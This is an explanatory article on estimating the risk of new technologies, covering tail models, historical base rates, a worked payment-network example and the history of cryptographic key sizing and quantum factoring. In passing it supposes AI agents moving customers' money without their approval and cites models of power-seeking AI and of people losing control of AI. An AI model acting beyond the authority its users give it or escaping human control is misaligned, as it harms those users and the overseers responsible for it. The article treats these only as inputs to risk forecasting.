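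If new weapons changed the curve's exponent only slightly, from −1.4 to −1, attacks above the threshold would become more than nine times as common, even if the total number of attacks stayed the same. The power-law forecast of the chance of such an attack in a decade with 2,000 attacks a year would rise from just under 50% to over 99%.

A technology could also make a rare kind of attack more frequent. Clauset and Woodard estimated the historical chance of a chemical or biological attack above the threshold at 2.3%, with an interval of 0 to 8.5%. The estimate is low largely because such attacks were rare at every size. If they became ten times as common and remained equally severe, the chance over a similar period would be about 21%.

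Some power laws have tails so heavy that their average is infinite, so they cannot give an expected loss. Clauset and Woodard fitted such a distribution to attacks by people from one country on targets in another. To get an expected loss, an analyst has to impose a maximum, such as the world's population, and the result then depends on that maximum.

### Tail models for AI

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies tail fitting to tests of AI models. It estimates how likely each query in a small test is to produce an unwanted behaviour, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk across a much larger deployment. The method relies on test queries resembling future ones. The paper suggests drawing queries from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast during deployment. That would help if what users ask changes gradually, but past chatbot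 queries are a poor sample of what an agent will face when it can also spend money.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes a link between sudden changes in AI systems and the tail of the loss distribution. In his model, some quantity such as computing power or the intensity of attacks on a system varies at random. Below a critical value, the loss is zero. Above it, the system jumps to a different state and the loss can be very large. Perrier argues that the probability of an extreme loss is then essentially the probability of crossing the critical value. A developer could limit the probability of an extreme loss by monitoring the probability of a crossing.

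For losses above some high level u, he uses the generalized Pareto distribution, a standard tail model in insurance. The chance that such a loss exceeds y is

(1 + ξ(y − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. Suppose u and β are both $10 million. With ξ = 0.5, about 1 in 2,600 of these losses exceeds $1 billion. With ξ = 1, the figure is 1 in 100. Anyone who wants to use the formula needs a good estimate of ξ, and Perrier has no data from which to estimate it.

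His argument is also inconsistent. It requires the distance past the critical value needed for a loss of size y to shrink to zero as y grows, but in his worked formula that distance increases with y. If so, the largest losses require going far past the critical value, and are less likely than merely crossing it. The model still supports a weaker result. No large loss can occur in it without a crossing, so the chance of crossing is an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe. That limit could be useful if someone knew which quantity to watch and where its critical value lay.

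### Records kept by survivors

Some events, such as a catastrophe that kills all life on Earth, can't appear in any record because they would leave nobody to write it. Anyone who looks for such events in their own past will find none, whether the risk was tiny or enormous. Several authors have concluded that this biases risk estimates based on history downwards, and they call the unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow".

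Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against this conclusion. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 inhabited planets, half with a 1% risk of extinction per century and half with a 50% risk. After ten centuries, about 452 of the safer planets still have inhabitants, while the more dangerous group will probably have one survivor or none. All the surviving planets have no extinction in their records, but someone who knew only that their planet had survived would have good reason to think it was one of the safer ones. On this reasoning, survival is evidence of low risk, unless one treats it as given before considering any other evidence.

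Even if survival counts as evidence, it is evidence only about risks people have already lived through, so ten safe centuries before a technology existed can't be used to estimate the risk in the first century with it.

Less extreme events can also destroy their own records. A company that goes bankrupt after an AI failure may never publish a report, and a fire may burn the log that would have explained how it started. These gaps are easier to fill because courts, creditors and neighbours survive and can supply some of the missing information.

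### Counting technologies instead of events

If a technology has no record of its own, an analyst can look at how earlier technologies turned out. Those earlier cases are called a reference class, and the frequency of an outcome among them is its base rate.

Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023) counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% per year. All 11 were wars, famines or epidemics. Events that killed at least 10% were about a tenth as common, which gives a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years.

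Steinhardt, who studies AI at the University of California, Berkeley, concludes from this list that novelty alone should not move an estimate far above the base rate. People have invented a great many technologies, and none has caused a catastrophe by his definition. The argument is a good reason not to assume that anything unprecedented must be extremely dangerous. It also gives an analyst a starting point when a product has no incident record.

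The strength of the argument depends on what counts as a technology. If the reference class contains 300 inventions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the chance of catastrophe per invention. If only 30 inventions were important enough to compare with AI, the limit is 10%. Even at 1% each, fifty new technologies would have a 39% chance of producing at least one catastrophe.

The result also depends on how an analyst attributes deaths to causes. Steinhardt's list attributes them to wars and epidemics, but armies fought those wars with manufactured weapons, and ships carried European diseases to the Americas. An analyst who counted these technologies as contributing causes could not say that the record contains no catastrophes caused partly by technology. Steinhardt observes that many catastrophes had several causes, and that nuclear weapons make the worst possible war worse.

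Years may also be the wrong unit for measuring how often catastrophes occur. Steinhardt notes that the world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900. If the risk comes with economic growth or technical progress, there should now be many more catastrophes per decade. He doubts this, because major famines and wars became less common after the middle of the 20th century. Better records of recent events make the long-run trend hard to judge.

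A more basic objection is that some inventions may differ in kind from everything before them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, with mixed effects. People can't put a ball back, because they have no reliable way to uninvent something. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and it would be missing from any record of past incidents because nobody would be left to add it.

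Inventors don't draw from the urn at random. They find the easier things first, and later inventions build on earlier ones and can be more powerful. A long run without a black ball would show that black balls are rare if the draws were random, but because they aren't, three hundred draws may reveal little about the balls that remain. Bostrom's comparison explains why the count can't rule out a black ball, but it doesn't show that the urn contains one.

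Steinhardt's solution is to check technologies for features that past catastrophes and extinctions had in common, such as organisms copying themselves and spreading among victims with no defences, or groups coordinating to seize resources. Most technologies have neither feature. Engineered viruses have the first, and he thinks AI could have both, because software can copy itself and developers could train systems to work together. He counts the clean record of earlier technologies, and the help AI might give against famine, as reasons to lower the estimate. From his count of past events, he puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years at 5%, and he adds 10 percentage points for AI based on his personal judgement.

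## How a term for future technologies is added

Steinhardt used his judgement to set his allowance for AI in one step. An analyst can instead estimate when a technology will arrive, how many events it will then cause and how much harm each event will do, and combine these estimates into the term for future technologies. Each estimate may be a poor guess, but critics can dispute them separately.

### The full formula

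The analyst lists the technologies that seem likely to matter. For each technology i, the analyst estimates the probability Pᵢ(s) that it has arrived by time s, the added rate rᵢ (the number of extra events per year once it has arrived), and the average severity Sᵢ of those events.

Multiplying Pᵢ(s) by rᵢ gives the extra event rate to expect at time s. Integrating this rate, which means adding it up over every moment from now until the forecast ends at time T, gives the expected number of extra events. Multiplying by Sᵢ turns that number into an expected loss. The analyst sums the losses over all the technologies, then adds a residual R for technologies missing from the list, and finally the record term:

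expected loss = λ·S·T + Σ rᵢ·Sᵢ·∫₀ᵀ Pᵢ(s) ds + R

Here λ is the event rate from the incident record and S is the average severity of recorded events. The record term is λ·S·T, and everything after it is the future term. The integral is the expected number of years of use before time T. The future term is therefore the usual product of rate, exposure and severity, except that the exposure may turn out to be zero.

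Clancy (2023) uses a model of this shape in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* to ask whether faster science does more good than harm. In his main scenario, the annual risk of a biological catastrophe jumps to a higher level once people can engineer dangerous new viruses. He calls the period after the jump the "time of perils".

The analyst must define "arrival," because years can pass between a technology's laboratory demonstration and its wide use. The added rate has to match whichever date the analyst picks.

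### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a payment network has had one major shutdown in fifty years, a rate of 0.02 a year. Its managers worry about AI agents that move customers' money without the customers' approval, because thousands of agents might react to the same rumour and overload the network. The managers guess that such agents will come into wide use at a rate of 0.1 a year, or roughly a 10% chance each year until it happens. They guess that the agents would then cause 0.03 extra shutdowns a year. For now, the managers leave out the residual.

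With a constant arrival rate of 0.1, the probability that the agents are in wide use by year s is

P(s) = 1 − e^(−0.1s)

This is 10% after one year, 39% after five and 63% after ten. It averages 37% over the decade, so the managers should expect about 3.7 years of use. The two terms are

record term: 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 shutdowns

future term: 0.03 × 3.68 = 0.11 shutdowns

The total is 0.31 expected shutdowns. If a shutdown from the old causes costs $50 million and one caused by agents costs $200 million, the record term is $10 million and the future term is $22 million. Agents account for about a third of the expected shutdowns but more than two thirds of the expected loss.

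The managers may also want the chance of at least one shutdown. As in Clauset and Woodard's calculation, this is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard (the event rate added up over the period). For the record term alone, H is 0.20, so the chance is about 18%.

Putting the total of 0.31 into the same formula would give 27%, which is slightly too high because the arrival date is uncertain. If the agents came into wide use tomorrow, H would be 0.50 and the chance of a shutdown 39%. If they did not come into use within the decade, the chance would stay at 18%. Averaging the chance over all possible arrival dates gives about 26%.

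The future term matters more in longer forecasts. Over one year, the agents add only 0.0015 expected shutdowns to the record's 0.02. Over twenty years, they add 0.34 to the record's 0.40, and after about 28 years their total is larger than the record's.

The example assumes that the full added rate applies from the day the agents arrive. If the rate climbed steadily from zero to 0.03 over five years as customers adopted the agents, the future term would be 0.07 instead of 0.11.

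Introducing a technology can also be dangerous in itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the timing of AI development, calls the danger of advancing to a more capable AI model "step hazard" and the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world "state hazard". The managers' 0.03 a year is a state hazard. If connecting the agents to the network also added a one-time risk of 0.05 expected shutdowns, the future term would grow by 0.05 × 63%, or about 0.03. In the paper's model, slowing AI development adds months of state hazard but doesn't change the total step hazard.

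### A wide range for the added rate

The managers have no data on the added rate, so 0.03 extra shutdowns a year could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the rate is 0.003, the future term is about 0.01. If the rate is 0.3, the future term is 1.1, more than five times the record term.

Such a wide range is realistic. Clancy took his forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people debated and forecast long-run catastrophes. Half were superforecasters, who have a good record in short-term forecasting, and half were experts in the subjects. He estimates that the experts' forecasts implied an annual risk of extinction from new biological dangers 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did, even after the two groups had discussed the question together.

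Suppose the managers consider rates of 0.003, 0.03 and 0.3 a year equally likely. The average rate is then 0.111 a year, and the future term is 0.41 shutdowns, nearly four times what the middle rate gives. The highest rate accounts for 90% of the average, so doubling that rate would raise the future term by 90%. Replacing the lowest rate with zero would reduce the term by only 1%.

The median does not show this effect. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* illustrates this using a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied the probabilities of six steps to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI. His single-number estimates give a risk of about 5%. When the article's model replaces each number with a wide distribution around it, the median risk falls to about 0.75%, while the mean barely changes.

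Uncertainty does not make AI safer. In a model where people must instead solve six problems to avoid catastrophe, the same uncertainty raises the median risk. To calculate an expected loss, an insurer needs the mean in both cases.

Anyone can raise the mean by assuming higher values at the upper end, so analysts should spend most of their effort on the evidence for those values. They can also report the chance of at least one event, which is less sensitive to them. In the example, this chance is 19% at the lowest added rate and 57% at the highest. It cannot exceed 70%, however dangerous the agents are, because there is a 37% chance that they will not come into wide use within the decade.

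### Technologies that change existing risks

Addition suits a technology that causes a new kind of event, such as the mass withdrawals. If a technology makes existing events more frequent, the analyst should multiply the recorded rate instead:

expected events = λ·∫₀ᵀ [1 + (m − 1)·P(s)] ds

where m is the factor by which the rate changes after arrival. With m = 2.5, the payment network's rate goes from 0.02 to 0.05 a year after the agents arrive, the same as adding 0.03. The expected number over ten years is again 0.31.

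The two forms give different answers when the size of the network or the number of new technologies changes. If the network grows until its recorded causes alone would produce 0.06 shutdowns a year, adding 0.03 gives 0.09, while multiplying by 2.5 gives 0.15. With two such technologies in use on the original network, addition gives 0.08 shutdowns a year and multiplication gives 0.125.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes models of cyberattacks in which AI can increase the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance that each step succeeds and the harm from a successful attack. If AI raised all four by half, the expected loss from one-step attacks would be about five times as high, because the increases multiply. Adding the four increases would make it only three times as high.

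A technology may also make events more severe without making them more frequent. If the agents caused no additional shutdowns but doubled the cost of each one by putting more payments through the network, the future term would be 0.02 × 3.68 × $50 million, or about $3.7 million. An estimate that only counted events would miss this increase.

#### Defensive technologies

Defensive technologies have an m below 1. If software that repairs security flaws automatically had the same chance of arriving as the agents and halved the rate of existing shutdowns, the expected number over ten years would fall from 0.20 to 0.16, so the software would contribute −0.04 to the future term. The analyst would also have to decide whether the software works against mass withdrawals, which don't exploit flaws in the code.

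*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the risk that people lose control of AI during a period of very rapid progress. It adds state hazard and step hazard, then multiplies the sum by a factor that shrinks as safety research accumulates. In its baseline, the cumulative hazard is 1.39, half from each source, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by 0.36. If developers did that research before the period began, the cumulative hazard would fall to about 0.49 and the chance of catastrophe to 39%.

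The factor of 0.36 strongly affects the answer, but it isn't a measurement. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

Forecasters can make the opposite mistake by leaving defence out. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* discusses "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to prevent a disaster they can see coming. A warning that something will happen unless people act can turn into a prediction that it will happen. Jackson and colleagues make a related criticism of current AI risk models, most of which model one likely attack against a fixed set of defences. In practice, defenders adapt, sometimes during the attack, and attackers adapt too.

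The tournament forecasts Clancy uses suggest that some experts expect defences to catch up. The subject experts' median forecast for an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity was 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. The risk therefore rises by about 0.34 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, but by only 0.045 a year between 2050 and 2100. A model with a permanent jump in risk would not fit these figures.

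Better defence is one possible explanation for the slowdown. Another is that people may not scale their answers properly to a longer period. The risk that the same experts forecast from natural pathogens also rises more slowly over time, by 0.2 percentage points a year at first and about 0.06 later. The superforecasters' figure for engineered pathogens rises at nearly the same rate throughout.

### Double counting

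An upward trend in the record may already reflect new technologies. Suppose the payment network's shutdown rate had been rising by 10% a year because criminals kept adopting new tools. Projecting that trend gives 0.33 expected shutdowns over the next decade, compared with 0.20 at a constant rate. Adding 0.11 for the agents would bring the total to 0.44, but if the agents are the next of these new tools, the trend already includes an allowance for them.

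The analyst can avoid counting incidents twice by holding the record term, which is based on past incidents, at today's rate and adding each new technology separately. Alternatively, the analyst can keep the trend in the record term and add only technologies that would make the rate grow faster than it has so far. The projections of AI incidents by Cebrian and colleagues extend past growth, so adding a separate term for ordinary new chatbots would count many of the same incidents twice. With either method, growth that comes only from heavier use of existing products belongs in the record term.

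Separating the two terms becomes harder once a technology has spread. Jackson and colleagues expect it to become increasingly difficult to find out how often cyberattacks succeed without AI, because attackers will use AI in ways that outsiders cannot see. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. Researchers may then have to measure uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success due to AI, by comparing volunteers who have AI with volunteers who don't. An analyst who expects this problem can fix a baseline date now and save the data from before it.

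Unlike estimates of separate risks, two estimates of the same risk should not be added together. Suppose the managers calculate 0.11 shutdowns from their scenario, while the history of similar financial technologies suggests 0.05. Both numbers estimate the risk from the agents, so adding them to get 0.16 would count that risk twice. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* instead takes a weighted average of the estimates from a detailed model and from broader historical comparisons. Equal weights would give 0.08 here.

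An event can also drop out of the calculation. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British insurers, warns about this in its 2016 guidance on the money insurers set aside for claims. If a firm removes an unusually large loss from its data, it has to allow for that loss elsewhere, unless it can show that nothing similar could happen again. The payment network has only one shutdown on record, so if the managers dismissed it as a freak accident, their record term would fall from 0.20 to zero.

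### One algorithm behind several technologies

Technologies on the list may depend on the same discovery. Suppose an insurer lists five, each with a 20% chance of arriving and causing a loss of $100 million. The expected loss is $100 million, whether or not the technologies are connected. If they arrive independently, the chance of losing at least $400 million is about 0.7%. If all five need the same algorithm and are certain to arrive once somebody finds it, the chance of losing $500 million is 20%.

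When effects multiply, a shared cause changes the average as well. For any two uncertain quantities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x]·E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E means the average and the covariance, cov, is positive when the two tend to be high together. Suppose two technologies each have a 50% chance of arriving, and each would multiply the incident rate by 2.5. If they are independent, the average combined multiplier is 1.75 × 1.75, or about 3.1. If one algorithm enables both, it is about 3.6, because there is an even chance of a multiplier of 6.25 and an even chance of no change.

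Jackson and colleagues report that most AI risk models leave out such connections by assuming their inputs are independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, likewise find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect dependence. They recommend building estimates on causal scenarios, so that the links between events are visible before anyone assigns numbers.

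Estimating every connection is rarely practical, because five inputs have 10 pairs that might be related and ten inputs have 45. Jackson and colleagues caution that a more detailed model can just contain more guesses. If one algorithm is the main shared cause, the analyst can calculate the loss once assuming somebody finds it and once assuming nobody does, then weight the two results by their probabilities. This requires only one extra probability, though it is hard to estimate.

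### Reporting and revising the estimate

An analyst who publishes only a total hides the fact that its parts come from very different kinds of evidence. The payment network's managers could report their estimate like this:

| Term | Expected shutdowns in ten years | Evidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 0.20 | One shutdown in fifty years | Another shutdown, or a long period without one |
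| Payment agents | 0.11 (range 0.01 to 1.1) | The managers' guesses | Wide use of agents, a near miss, or a test with simulated customers |
| Technologies not on the list | Not estimated | None | A shutdown with a cause that nobody had listed |

Writing "not estimated" is more honest than entering a zero. Jackson and colleagues note that a model covering only some scenarios may give a lower bound on the total risk. Such a model can help people compare safety measures, but it is poor evidence that a system is safe enough to release.

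Small omissions can also add up. The PRA tells insurers that they must consider the combined effect of their approximations, even if each is unimportant on its own. If the managers left out twenty technologies that each add 0.01 shutdowns, they would omit 0.2 shutdowns, as much as the entire record term.

The PRA considers a projection from past data unlikely to be enough on its own, but it also rejects adding a simple percentage without justification. In the example, adding 50% to the record term would give 0.30, almost the same as the full calculation. But nobody could say which technology the extra 50% covered, or what the managers should do with it when payment agents arrived.

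Touzet and colleagues recommend updating risk models with new incidents and test results. At the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper, 22 experts did not agree on how often to update, but they generally preferred updating in response to new evidence over following a fixed schedule alone. Possible triggers include the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, or the failure of a core assumption. Recognizing a failed assumption requires a list of the assumptions and the evidence for each.

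When the agents come into wide use, their probability of having arrived becomes 100% in the formula, and the future term for the next ten years rises from 0.11 to 0.30, even though no agent has yet caused a shutdown. After that, the managers can use experience to correct the added rate. If they began with 0.003, 0.03 and 0.3 as equally likely annual rates, five years of use without an agent-caused shutdown would reduce the average from 0.111 to 0.046 a year. One such shutdown in the first year would raise it to 0.27.

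As these observations accumulate, the managers should move the risk from agents out of the future term and into the record term. They should decide in advance how many years or events this will take, and delete the old entry when they make the move. They also need to divide the number of agent-caused shutdowns by only the years in which agents were in use. One such shutdown in five years is a rate of 0.2 a year. Pooling it with the older shutdown and dividing by all fifty-five years would give a rate of 0.036 a year for the whole network, less than a fifth of the rate for agents alone.

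## Undiscovered algorithms: how cryptographers have allowed for them

The payment network's managers had nothing to check their guesses against. Cryptographers have made similar guesses about undiscovered mathematical methods since the 1970s, and enough time has passed to compare several of those guesses with what happened.

### Safety against the best known attack

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. Someone who tries every possible key will eventually read the message, so designers make the number of keys too large to search. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 1977 cipher, uses 56-bit keys, so there are about 72 quadrillion possible keys. Each additional bit would double that number.

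A large number of keys protects a message only if no method is faster than trying them all. With RSA, an encryption system from the same year, each user publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor the number (find the two primes) can read the user's messages. If trying primes one at a time were the best method, a 112-bit number would be about as safe as DES. Mathematicians know much faster methods, so the usual size today is 2,048 bits, or 617 digits. Nobody has proved that even faster methods don't exist.

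A clean record therefore shows only that nobody has published a fast enough method. Lenstra and Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, assume that unpublished work is many years ahead of published work. They tell a story about the cryptographer Michael Wiener, who in 1993 designed a $1 million machine that could find a DES key in 3.5 hours. After he presented the design at a conference, someone offered him a similar, five-year-old machine for 85% of the cost.

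### A model of key sizes

Lenstra and Verheul's model gives the shortest key that should be safe until a given year. It starts from DES, which they assume was safe enough for business use until 1982. Breaking DES takes about 500,000 Mips years. One Mips year is the amount of computing that a VAX 11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s, does in a year.

The model then assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, that attackers' budgets double every ten years, and that better algorithms halve the work of breaking RSA every 18 months. The last assumption allows for undiscovered algorithms. Lenstra and Verheul based it on the previous 25 years, when better algorithms had helped attackers about as much as faster computers had.

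The amount of computing that should be out of an attacker's reach in year y is

W(y) = 500,000 × 2^((y − 1982)/1.5) × 2^((y − 1982)/10) Mips years

By 2026, 44 years after the starting point, computing power has doubled 29.3 times and budgets have doubled 4.4 times. These 33.7 doublings give about 7.1 × 10^15 Mips years. The model assumes that attackers have to search all the keys of a cipher like DES, so each doubling requires one more bit. The key needs 56 + 33.7 bits, which rounds up to 90.

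The calculation for RSA starts in 1999, when a team factored a 512-bit number using less than 10,000 Mips years of work. In the calculation, better algorithms halve the work 18 times over the 27 years to 2026. To compensate, the number has to be 262,144 times harder to factor by the methods of 1999. Using a formula for how the work grows with the size of the number, Lenstra and Verheul get 2,236 bits. Without the allowance for algorithms undiscovered in 1999, the same formula gives about 1,530 bits, so the allowance accounts for nearly a third of the recommended length.

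Future attacks on elliptic-curve systems, which use a different mathematical problem, were harder to allow for because the known attacks had hardly improved. Lenstra and Verheul offered two key sizes for 2026: 170 bits if progress remained that slow, and 205 bits if attacks improved as quickly as those on RSA. They feared, though, that any new insight would be fatal to these systems, in which case the extra 35 bits would help little.

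They also warned that "a single bright idea" could make any of the popular systems much weaker or useless. Their model doesn't quantify that risk, and it leaves out quantum computers, which they thought might not be feasible.

### RSA-129 and later factoring records

In 1977 Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years, assuming the best algorithm then known and an imaginary computer that could do a billion of the necessary multiplications a second. The inventors then offered $100 to anyone who could read a message protected by a 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* (Atkins, Graff and colleagues, 1994), whose title is the secret message, describes how the team did this in April 1994, after about seven months of work by some 600 volunteers with more than 1,600 machines.

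Atkins and colleagues suspect that Rivest miscounted the zeros and should have written 4 quadrillion years, though he no longer remembered how he had reached his figure. But better algorithms account for far more of the error. On Rivest's imaginary computer, a method invented after 1977 would have had a fair chance of factoring RSA-129 in two months, which is 240 quadrillion times faster than his estimate. Both calculations assume the same machine, so none of that difference comes from faster hardware. By 2015, factoring RSA-129 took about a day and cost about $30 on rented computers.

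Atkins and colleagues calculated that factoring a 512-bit number by their method would take at least 500,000 Mips years, but warned that a newer algorithm might do better and advised against any firm prediction. Five years later, the team in Lenstra and Verheul's example factored a 512-bit number with the newer algorithm, using less than a fiftieth of that computing effort.

Later records provide a test of the model's assumed rate of improvement. A factoring project that started with the 155-digit (512-bit) record of 1999, and whose budget grew as the model assumes, should have reached about 245 digits by the end of 2009 and 365 by early 2020 if algorithms improved at the assumed rate. Without better algorithms, it should have reached about 200 and 253 digits by those dates. The 2009 record of 232 digits, which Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*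 compares with Rivest's estimate, was between the two predictions. The 2020 record was 250 digits, slightly below even the prediction without better algorithms.

Lenstra and Verheul's allowance was therefore probably too generous for the second decade, although records also depend on how much people are willing to spend on them, and they leave out secret work. When choosing keys, it is safer to allow too much than too little. The error would have given a user who followed the table slower encryption.

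### The collapse of SIKE

SIKE was an encryption system meant to withstand quantum computers, and a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition to choose new standards. The underlying scheme dates from 2011, and SIKE advanced to the competition's fourth round on 5 July 2022 (Castryck and Decru, 2023). Castryck and Decru broke it before the end of that month. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2022) reports breaking the lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core.

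Longer keys, the usual remedy for gradual progress in attacks, did little to protect SIKE. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) gives times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours to break the three higher security levels. The strongest version should have been many billions of times harder to break than the weakest, but it took only about 20 times as long.

David Jao, who co-invented the 2011 scheme, called the result legitimate and "very impressive" on NIST's forum. A modification might have stopped this version of the attack, but Jao (2022), in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, cautioned that "attacks always get better, never worse". The attack relied on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before the scheme.

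Eleven years without a break was weaker evidence of security than it may have seemed. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/11, or about 0.27 breaks a year, and Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 13 chance of a break in the twelfth year. Both rules assume that the years were independent trials, so they overstate the evidence if reviewers kept trying the same kinds of mathematics.

A risk estimate can express the gradual improvement in factoring as a rate, and users can respond to that improvement with longer keys. For a sudden break, the estimate needs a separate probability, multiplied by the value of everything the system protects. Earlier breaks could provide a rough base rate. Lenstra and Verheul mention two, of the knapsack systems of the 1980s and of a special class of elliptic curves. But a base rate drawn from new systems may not apply well to one that has survived decades of attacks.

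Cryptographers can also reduce the risk by using two systems together, so that an attacker has to break both. If each has a 5% chance of a sudden break within ten years, and the breaks are independent, the chance of both being broken is 0.25%. If a single discovery would break both, the chance is still 5%.

### A known algorithm without a machine

RSA is also vulnerable to a known algorithm that nobody can yet run on numbers as large as those RSA uses. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. It is still uncertain how many qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, this would take and when someone will build a machine with that many.

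*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that a quantum computer would need 20 million qubits to break 2,048-bit RSA. Six years later, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) reduced the estimate to under a million, with the same assumptions about the hardware. The calculation would take up to a week instead of eight hours, so the total work, measured in qubits multiplied by hours, hardly changed, but a smaller machine will probably be available sooner.

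The reduction depended on a method that Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found in 2024. It needs only slightly more than n/2 error-corrected qubits to factor an n-bit number, where researchers had widely assumed that at least n were required. Their method used roughly a thousand times as many operations as the 2019 design, but Gidney then cut that number by a factor of more than 100.

Estimates published in 2026 are lower still, but they assume different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) requires each qubit to have more connections to others. The lowest figure in the table comes from Alice & Bob, a company that builds "cat" qubits, which resist one common type of error.

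| Published | Qubits for 2,048-bit RSA | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Square grid of qubits |
| 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as 2019 |
| February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Up to ten connections per qubit |
| 2026, Alice & Bob | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits |

The smaller machines may not be easier to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a simpler device with half a million qubits is probably more feasible than the Pinnacle design. According to ScienceAlert's *Encryption That Protects Your Bank Account Could Fall to a Quantum Computer*, the Alice & Bob result is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. The result assumes that a cat qubit can go 100 years without the error in question. UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in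 3 days* reports that the company has achieved an average of 44 minutes, and that about 45,000 qubits would be needed if the error occurred roughly once an hour.

Over a longer period, the fall looks almost regular. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) puts the requirement at about a billion qubits in 2010 and a million in 2025. On average, that is a halving every 18 months, the same rate that Lenstra and Verheul assumed for ordinary attacks on RSA. But the fall included large jumps, and an organisation that had planned around the 2019 figure could not have predicted the next jump from that figure alone.

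Experts have brought their timelines forward too. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, published in March 2026, asked 26 experts when a quantum computer would be able to break current encryption. On average, they put the chance at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. The ten-year figure in the previous edition was 19–34% (Mosca and Piani, 2024, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*). The low and high figures come from the bottom and top of the ranges the experts chose.

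Other forecasts give earlier dates. According to ITPro's *Google just revised its ‘Q-Day’ timeline*, Google warned that such a machine could arrive as soon as 2029. Project Eleven (2026) has a baseline of 2033, an optimistic scenario of 2030 and a pessimistic one of 2042. Many of these forecasters have a commercial interest in the answer. Project Eleven and evolutionQ, where Mosca and Piani work, both sell protection against quantum computers.

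### Mosca's inequality

An attacker doesn't need the machine today to threaten today's messages. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary* describes "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which someone copies encrypted messages and stores them until a quantum computer can read them. Michele Mosca's inequality expresses the resulting deadline. Some data will be exposed if

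x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, and z is the number of years until the machine exists.

Suppose a clinic must keep its patients' records secret for ten years and needs five years to replace its encryption, starting in 2026. If the machine arrives in 2033, z is 7 and x + y is 15. The last records sent under the old encryption, in 2031, should stay secret until 2041, but an attacker who copied them could read them in 2033, eight years too early. A shop whose card details expire after one year would be safe with the same five-year replacement, because 1 + 5 is less than 7.

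Since nobody knows z, the clinic can use the survey's probabilities instead. The chance that the machine arrives within 15 years, and so exposes some records, is 51–70%. If the clinic could replace its encryption immediately, only the ten years of secrecy would matter, and the chance would fall to 28–49%. The remaining risk would come from records it has already sent.

In the payment network's formula, a technology causes no harm until it arrives, and only use after that counts as exposure. Stored messages, however, are exposed as soon as someone copies them. An analyst who waited for the first quantum break-in before adding it to the risk estimate would leave out years of messages that attackers had already copied.

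### Guarantees against any algorithm

A few methods are safe whatever algorithm an attacker discovers. The simplest is the one-time pad. Suppose the message is the digit 4 and the key is a random digit, 3. The sender adds them, dropping any tens, and transmits 7. An eavesdropper who sees the 7 learns nothing about the message, because each of the ten possible messages gives 7 with exactly one key, and all ten keys are equally likely. A longer message needs a fresh random digit for each of its digits. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that this method is perfectly secret, so even a quantum computer can't break it.

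The proof that a one-time pad is unbreakable assumes that the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. Soviet officials reused pads in the 1940s, so American codebreakers were able to read some of their messages. The pad also doesn't hide a message's length, prevent someone from altering the message in transit, or stop a thief from reading it on the recipient's desk. Most people don't use one-time pads because a key that long is as hard to deliver secretly as the messages themselves.

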